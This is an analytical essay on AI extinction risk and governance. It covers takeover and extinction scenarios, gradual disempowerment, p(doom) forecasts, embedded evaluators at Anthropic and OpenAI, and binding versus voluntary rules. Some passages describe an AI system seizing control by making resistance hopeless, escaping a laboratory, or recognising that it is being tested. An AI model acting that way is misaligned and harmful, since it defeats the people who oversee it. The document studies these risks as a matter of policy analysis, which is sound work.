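The group's other objection is that an AI system might take control first and cause extinction later. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, with a population of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI system might similarly take control by showing that resistance was hopeless, and could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

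This objection is stronger because it relaxes three of RAND's four requirements. A system that had already gained the decisive strategic advantage Carlsmith describes would have physical reach and little need for secrecy, and it could make people build the machines that would replace them. The Dutch comparison is imperfect, though, because the German army had already invaded, whereas an AI system would first have to acquire comparable force. On the other hand, Allied armies later freed the Netherlands, and humanity has no outside allies to free it.

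The group says only that extinction could follow "if desired", but a system in control might cause extinction without desiring it. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) observes that colonial powers often destroyed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were in the way. A system that gradually took over farmland for other purposes could do the same. RAND found that extinction couldn't happen by accident, but it studied three scenarios in which people could still resist, not a slow displacement that they had lost the power to stop. Whether such a system would leave people enough to live on depends on its goals, which neither RAND nor its critics studied.

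### A chain of separate claims

Whereas RAND started with extinction and worked backwards, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) start with a first failure and work forwards in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They call this a failure-mode analysis, after a method in which engineers list the ways a machine's parts could fail and score each one for likelihood and ease of detection. But they give no scores or probabilities and describe their analysis as conceptual. The October 2026 preprint doesn't test any scenario against data, so it can't show how likely extinction is. It is more useful for separating claims that people often treat as the same.

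In their main example, all of the following have to happen:

1. An AI system, or somebody using one, starts a harmful process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. The survivors can't preserve or rebuild what they need.

Each step needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the first step and, on a small scale, the second. It provides little evidence for the third and fourth, because people contained the attack within days.

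Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish three permanent losses: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a state in which people survive but have no influence over their future. Their formula for the chance of at least one of these is

P(permanent loss) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without C)

Here C is a civilisation-wide catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three losses if C happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 95%, and the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe is 1%. The first term is then 0.5% and the total is 1.5%, so a study of catastrophes alone could miss most of the risk.

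Q can also be misleading by itself. Suppose better safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, mainly by preventing catastrophes people would have recovered from, and the first term of the formula fell from 0.5% to 0.4%. Q would then fall from 95% to 92%, so people would be less likely to come through a catastrophe if one happened, even though they were safer overall.

### When every system works as intended

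Kasirzadeh, who wants AI developers to learn from older safety sciences, has also studied how AI might cause a permanent loss without taking over. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive risk, in which something like an uncontrollable superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller harms that weaken the economy, politics and security. These harms interact and wear society down until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

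For example, a country might become less able to defend its power grid as cyberattacks get cheaper, while fake videos make people distrust official warnings. Either problem would be manageable alone. But if an attack cut off the electricity for a month, many people might ignore instructions about where to find food and water.

The accumulative risk is largely architectural, because it consists of practical risks that institutions could reduce one at a time. But different institutions handle cyberattacks, fake videos and emergency planning, and there may be nobody responsible for the combined risk. The argument is more convincing about collapse than about extinction. RAND's point about scattered survivors still applies, so accumulated harms would not kill everyone without some further cause.

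Gradual disempowerment doesn't even require a collapse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of these roles, that need would shrink. The process could go roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers and managers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and their competitors have to follow.
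2. Wages make up less of the economy, so governments depend less on taxes from workers. They also need fewer officials and soldiers.
3. Strikes and refusals to serve lose their force, which gives companies and governments less reason to listen to people.
4. Organisations that benefit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and this makes further replacement easier.

People could collectively lose control of where society was going even if every AI system in this scenario did exactly what its owner asked and each decision to use one was sensible.

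Delegation doesn't have to end this way. People often hand over decisions and take them back when they are dissatisfied. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, which would preserve some of people's influence. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential outcome only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore their influence. But a formal right to take a decision back may be of little use. A hospital could have the right to switch off its triage system and still be unable to do without it, if it had stopped employing nurses who knew how to sort patients and training new ones would take years.

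Gradual disempowerment is clearly a problem of institutional design, since it could happen without any model or system malfunctioning. People would also have time to notice it and respond, unlike in a sudden takeover. But fixing it would be harder than this suggests, because the governments that would have to change the rules would also be losing their reasons to listen to the public.

Humanity could survive permanent disempowerment. People without influence might live comfortably as long as the systems around them kept providing food and energy. They would be in danger if those systems stopped, or if the land and electricity they relied on became more valuable for something else, because they would no longer have a way to object.

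### Obedient systems and dangerous power

A perfectly obedient AI system gives its power to whoever it obeys. Nielsen therefore thinks the danger comes from the power itself, whether a machine or a person uses it, and that it is a mistake to concentrate on whether a superintelligence would escape human control. He builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis that there may be some cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one, but if one exists, a superintelligence could help people find it much sooner.

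The more people have such power, the more likely it is that at least one of them will use it. If each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 0.1% with ten holders and about 63% with 10,000. Making every system more obedient to its owner wouldn't change either figure.

A developer could train its system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to be unstable. Armed forces and other groups will want systems with fewer limits, and they can adapt the same training methods to build them. He thinks alignment work may even increase the danger. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, which helped start the race to build more powerful systems. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which may need to improve for the swimmer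 to reach the Olympics, though someone who trained only for strength would eventually swim worse.

This criticism goes further than his main argument requires. Even if obedient systems can be dangerous, that doesn't mean disobedient ones would be safer, and he accepts that keeping control may help. Barak's reply to Yudkowsky also applies here, because AI could strengthen those who defend against a dangerous technology as well as those who might use it.

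Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will adapt, as they have before. Someone in 5000 BC who learned that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power might have expected universal ruin, but people developed the rule of law and other ways to restrain one another. He agrees that this helped a great deal, but doubts that institutions will improve fast enough this time. Better design could therefore solve the problem he describes only at the level of institutions. Changing a single AI system would not solve it, because that system may be working perfectly.

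Some sceptics also think that the people behind AI matter more than rogue machines. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) concludes from this that the talk of extinction is a panic. Nielsen draws the opposite conclusion, because people with enough power could cause an extinction too. Someone who finds a robot takeover implausible has therefore rejected only one possible route to extinction.

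### What the percentages mean

AI researchers often call their estimate of the chance of disaster p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

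The table compares these figures with others from Harford, wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), and The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

| Who made the estimate | What would happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans. | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", which Harford's account doesn't define further | No date given | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
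| Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or side effects such as war. | Within a year | Maybe 20% |
| Nine expert forecasters, in 2023 | An AI catastrophe kills most of humanity. | 2200 | 30.5% |
| A study with 89 "superforecasters", who have unusually good records, and other experts | AI causes human extinction. | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI forecasters in a project called AIRO | AI kills about a billion people. | 2050 | Less than 5% |

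Many of these estimates aren't comparable because they cover different events over different periods. Shlegeris's includes a major war that most people survive, while Hubinger's doesn't. Such details are easily lost in reporting. The Irish Times, for example, reported a 10% chance of extinction by the next men's football World Cup, in 2030, apparently combining Hubinger's ten-year estimate with Coxon's warning about the end of the decade.

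Different definitions don't explain the whole spread, however. In the study that put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, the estimated chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was still only 2.1%. In a passage from her book *Prophecy* that appeared in the newspaper, the philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless", although she suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

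An insurer's estimate that a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year comes from records of many similar houses. There are no such records for extinction, so Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. Such beliefs can still be accurate or inaccurate. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen, and anyone can check whether they did.

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in this way, because nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened. Even survival may provide little evidence. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction over the next ten years at 10% and another at 0.1%, and you trust them equally. If humanity is still here in ten years, you should trust the second person only slightly more, by about 53% to 47%.

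Vermeer has said that these predictions look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies". The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that they all depend on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. This is a good reason not to treat either 10% or 0.38% as a measurement. Vermeer's conclusion that extinction would be "very hard" also relies on untestable assumptions about what a future system could do.

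AIRO, a forecasting project that involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tries to get round the problem by also predicting smaller AI disasters, such as those that kill 1,000 people or cost a billion pounds. These predictions can be checked, and Harford thinks they may reveal something about larger risks. They would be most informative if large disasters were bigger versions of small ones. If extinction needs extra steps, as RAND found, or comes from a system that waits until it can win, accurate predictions of small disasters would be much weaker evidence about extinction risk.

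### A risk that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, like the asteroid YR4. The asteroid was either on course to hit Earth or it wasn't, so the astronomers' 2% estimate reflected only their incomplete knowledge of its path. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where much of the uncertainty comes from decisions nobody has made yet, so more research can't settle whether it will happen.

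The comparison makes research a priority, but AI doesn't fit the category neatly. Unlike an asteroid's path, the risk from AI depends partly on what companies and governments will choose to do, as with nuclear war, and partly on facts about how training works, which researchers may discover. Testing could also add to the risk, because the most informative test of a superintelligence would be to build one, whereas astronomers could watch YR4 without making a collision more likely.

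A speculative risk can also justify action before anyone knows its size. When the estimated chance of YR4 hitting Earth passed 1%, an international network of astronomers issued a formal warning, and observatories kept tracking the asteroid. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI poses no risk of extinction, but thinks that if there is a risk, it is 10%. Their overall estimate is 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. With more than eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means over 80 million deaths on average, roughly as many as in the Second World War.

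This reasoning has a weakness because nobody measured the 90% or the 10%. Someone who can choose those numbers freely can justify almost any precaution, including very expensive ones. The calculation also doesn't show which precautions would work. In Scientific American, Vermeer rejects shutting AI development down because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened extinction: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the chemicals that heat the planet most, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The first three would make RAND's scenarios harder to carry out but would do little about gradual disempowerment or a method nobody has thought of.

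## Can poor governance be fixed by better institutional design?

Whichever route to disaster seems most likely, someone must decide whether an AI system is safe enough to run, and someone must be able to stop it. Such arrangements are also designed, and for any system they determine who sets its limits, who checks that it stays within them, who can stop it, and what information reaches these people in time. For a new medicine, a regulator sets the standard, examines the trial data and can refuse or withdraw approval, and doctors report side effects after the launch. Developers of the most capable AI models do most of these jobs themselves, and Carlucci and colleagues found that the developers' published documents name nobody as responsible for several of them.

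### When the overseer works for the overseen

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that this arrangement is a structural defect, which stricter internal rules can't repair. The argument has four steps:

1. Governing is like refereeing or licensing, because the judge's authority can't come from the party being judged. Drivers who issued their own licences would not really be licensed.
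2. AI companies set their own danger thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether the results are good enough.
3. Outside regulators mostly learn what the companies report, so they depend on the companies' cooperation as well.
4. That cooperation becomes less reliable as the threat becomes more serious. If an AI system were acting on its own, there might be nobody to cooperate with.

Greater skill inside the company wouldn't solve the problem, because even if an auditor on its payroll never made a mistake, outsiders would have only the company's word for it. Other industries require independent checks for this reason. The United States wrote financial auditors' independence into law in 2002 after earlier arrangements had failed, and drug companies don't approve their own drugs.

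The history is more mixed than these examples suggest. American aviation regulators let aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work, including on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The case supports Sawaf's worry, but it also shows that regulators may still rely on a company's expertise even in a mature industry.

Under Sawaf's standard, a framework fails if it leaves any kind of threat uncovered, from a chatbot's bad advice to an agent acting without permission. Every existing framework fails this test, so it is of little use for choosing between imperfect frameworks, some of which are much better than others.

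The proposed remedy is a separate layer of software between an AI system and its users, run by an organisation that doesn't answer to the developer. It would check every request and action against rules written by governments before allowing it. Courts and auditors usually work after the fact, which is too slow for a system that acts in seconds.

Nobody has tested this design. If the layer were itself an AI model, it might share blind spots with the model it judged, and a break-in at the layer could expose every system that relied on it. The layer would also have to cover companies' internal tests, where the July attack on Hugging Face began.

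### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but report to an outside organisation, are a more modest way to combine access with independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company before release, it may recognise that it is being tested, and much of the risk depends on the procedures around it.

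In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have taken different approaches to doing so.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

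The evaluators can't see customers' data, privileged legal advice or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will usually try to share them when the stakes justify it. Withholding these details matters because a change in architecture can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Critics feared this when OpenAI used looping in Astra.

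OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. The other two are METR and Goodfire, which develops tools for looking inside models.

The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which staff they may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI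 replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

There are still good reasons to welcome the programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this and that the company chose credible partners, although he too concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers of the team's report should be able to learn what it couldn't check.

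Evaluators can lose their independence through money as well as through restricted access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, compares the situation to that of credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the firms they rated. Those agencies were legally separate from the banks that sold mortgage investments, but they still gave top ratings to many of the investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

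Fear can also stop information from reaching an evaluator. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

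Even a well-informed evaluator may have no power to stop a company's work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions. One remedy would be to give evaluators their own authority to halt work. For example, a company could let them pause a training run for three days, during which its directors would have to answer the evaluators' concerns in writing. Companies would then have a stronger reason to choose lenient evaluators, so someone else would have to appoint them.

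### Which of the new rules bind

By December 2026 governments and companies had introduced several measures to improve oversight, but only some have legal force.

| Measure | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can test a model, order changes or take it off the EU market. | Binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. |
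| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and pay for a yearly independent audit. | Binding, but these duties begin in 2028. |
| California's auditor registry | It records who works as an AI auditor. | A registry doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire an auditor. |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. | Voluntary |
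| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine their work. | The pledges are voluntary, though contracts set the terms once work begins. |
| Anthropic's policy on pausing | The company may pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. | Voluntary, and Anthropic weakened it in February 2026. |

The European law gives an outsider the clearest power to stop a model. The Commission can now examine a model itself and fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This weakens Sawaf's May claim that regulators learn about AI systems only through what companies report. But the law mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it offers less protection against a system that escapes from an American laboratory during testing.

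Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must also manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which many product rules would not cover.

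The auditors, however, will check whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself. The law lists what the framework must cover but leaves much of the judgement about acceptable risk to the developer, so a company with low standards might pass. TechNet, an industry group, objected in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without national standards. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

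President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but the accord still sets no penalty for breaking one.

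Courts can impose consequences afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those are allegations, and a lawsuit may take years to resolve.

### How competition weakens a promise

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, it no longer promises to do so when it lacks a significant lead over them. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone loses customers and influence, and its rivals may build the dangerous model anyway. But if every company adopted the same condition, none would have promised to pause in a close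 race, when cutting corners is most tempting.

Competition can also undermine a binding rule if the penalty is small. The maximum fine in Illinois is $3 million per violation. If a company could earn an extra $100 million by launching a month early, one fine would take only 3% of that gain. A European fine of 3% of turnover would cost a company with $20 billion in sales $600 million, and an order to withdraw the model could cost it more. Rules restrain a race when breaking them costs every competitor more than obeying them.

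In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have many times stopped companies from competing by neglecting safety. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking, clothing and aviation companies all once competed this way. They could do so because much of the harm fell on other people, and because customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger. They stopped once regulation made them bear the consequences themselves, through inspections, liability or honest labelling.

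Self-driving cars are their most recent example, and a less clear one. They say that regulation played a "small but helpful role" because the threat of losing a licence, as Cruise did, kept companies careful. Market pressure also did much to keep them careful, so the case shows only that light rules can be enough when it is easy to see who is at fault.

The older rules mostly followed visible harm. Steamboat boilers had been exploding for decades before Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. New York tightened its factory laws after a fire at the Triangle clothing factory killed 146 workers in 1911. Each of these disasters happened in one place, had a fairly obvious cause, and left everybody else alive to demand a change. An uncontrolled AI system might cause harm that is hard to trace, or so widespread that nobody could regulate afterwards.

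The incidents of 2026 partly answer this objection. They were visible and killed nobody, and within months they had led to pledges, an accord and a lawsuit. Governments can therefore act on a near miss. But most of what they obtained was voluntary, and judging by the steamboat laws, a weak response can last for years.

### Protection where people adopt it

If a hospital adopts a safer triage system, its patients benefit whatever other hospitals do, but with an extinction-level risk, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

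Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If nine of them adopt a design that cuts their own chance to 0.01% each, the total falls to about 1.1%. The tenth developer then accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk, so further work by the other nine would hardly reduce it.

The tenth developer may not be far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If all developers of closed models stopped for a year while developers of open models continued at the same pace, open models would catch up in about four months. People could then run equally capable models without the permission limits, monitors and evaluators that the careful companies had installed.

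The gap may be larger or smaller than average for a particular dangerous skill. Developers of open models also learn from closed ones, so they might slow down if the leading companies stopped. Four months is also enough time for some useful work, such as using a closed model to find and repair security flaws before an open model can exploit them. But a safety measure that takes a year and that only the leading companies adopt is unlikely to protect everybody.

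### Wide access or central control

The two views lead to opposite answers about the tenth developer. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand shocks from any source. They would protect computer networks and screen orders for the materials needed to make biological weapons. They also favour competition and cautiously support open models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no single company or government controls the technology.

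They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think it is impractical because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. Nonproliferation could also make disasters worse. If most products relied on one model, a single flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

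*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's opposing plan. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Much of it would work by tracking and controlling the specialised chips that developers need. They expect governments eventually to use it to halt development until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades.

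Barnett and Scher consider today's light regulation extremely unsafe. They doubt that defenders could keep up with everyone who had access to a powerful open model, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use than to defend against. They rate the risk of losing control as low under their proposed halt and high under light regulation, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. They also rate its risk of locking the world into a bad political order as medium, no better than under light regulation.

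Compromise is hard because an action that helps under one view can do harm under the other. For example, releasing a model's weights helps defenders and weakens monopolies, but no one can recall the model afterward.

### Measures that serve both views

Narayanan and Kapoor identify a group of policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be like, and several of them overlap with what Barnett and Scher want:

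- *Reporting.* Companies disclose incidents and risks, and the law protects employees who speak up.
- *Research and expertise.* Governments fund work on AI risks and hire people who understand it.
- *Warning and response.* Governments watch for new dangerous abilities and plan what to do in an emergency.
- *International cooperation.* Countries share evidence and agree on how to handle a crisis.

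Both sides could probably also accept better protection against the theft of unreleased models, and a named person at each company who can stop its systems. Barnett and Scher think the worldwide Off Switch should be uncontroversial too, because building it doesn't commit anyone to using it. That seems optimistic, because chip monitoring would have to begin long before a halt and would create the kind of central control that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

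These shared measures would give people better information and make them better able to respond. Governments would still have to decide, without knowing which view is right, whether to allow the release of a powerful open model or the next large training run.

### The cost of being wrong

| Policy | If people can keep control of AI | If a capable system could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience and wide access | Many people benefit, and defenders have strong tools. Some misuse becomes easier too. | Dangerous models may be running on thousands of computers before people recognise the problem, and nobody can recall them. |
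| Restriction and central control | A few companies or governments gain great power, benefits arrive late, and a fault in one model affects many products. | A halt gives researchers time, provided that countries obey it. Secret projects could continue. |

A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let p be the chance that AI would escape control without restrictions, L the harm this would cause, r the share of that harm that restrictions would prevent, and C the cost of the restrictions. They are worthwhile if

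p × r × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from a disaster would be 100 times the cost of restrictions. If restrictions would prevent half of the harm, they are worthwhile whenever p is above 2%. If they would prevent only 5% of it because they are hard to enforce, p has to be above 20%. If they would make a disaster more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation might, no value of p justifies them. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about restricting it if they disagree about whether restrictions would work.

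Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation as a guide to policy because nobody has a sound way to estimate the numbers. They add that a liberal government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They prefer policies that would still do some good, or at least no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

By that standard, it matters which mistakes people can reverse. If a temporary ban on releasing a certain kind of model proves mistaken, a government can lift it and lose only the benefits missed during the delay, unless the people who enforced the ban have become too powerful to remove. But nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but for open models this helps only before release.
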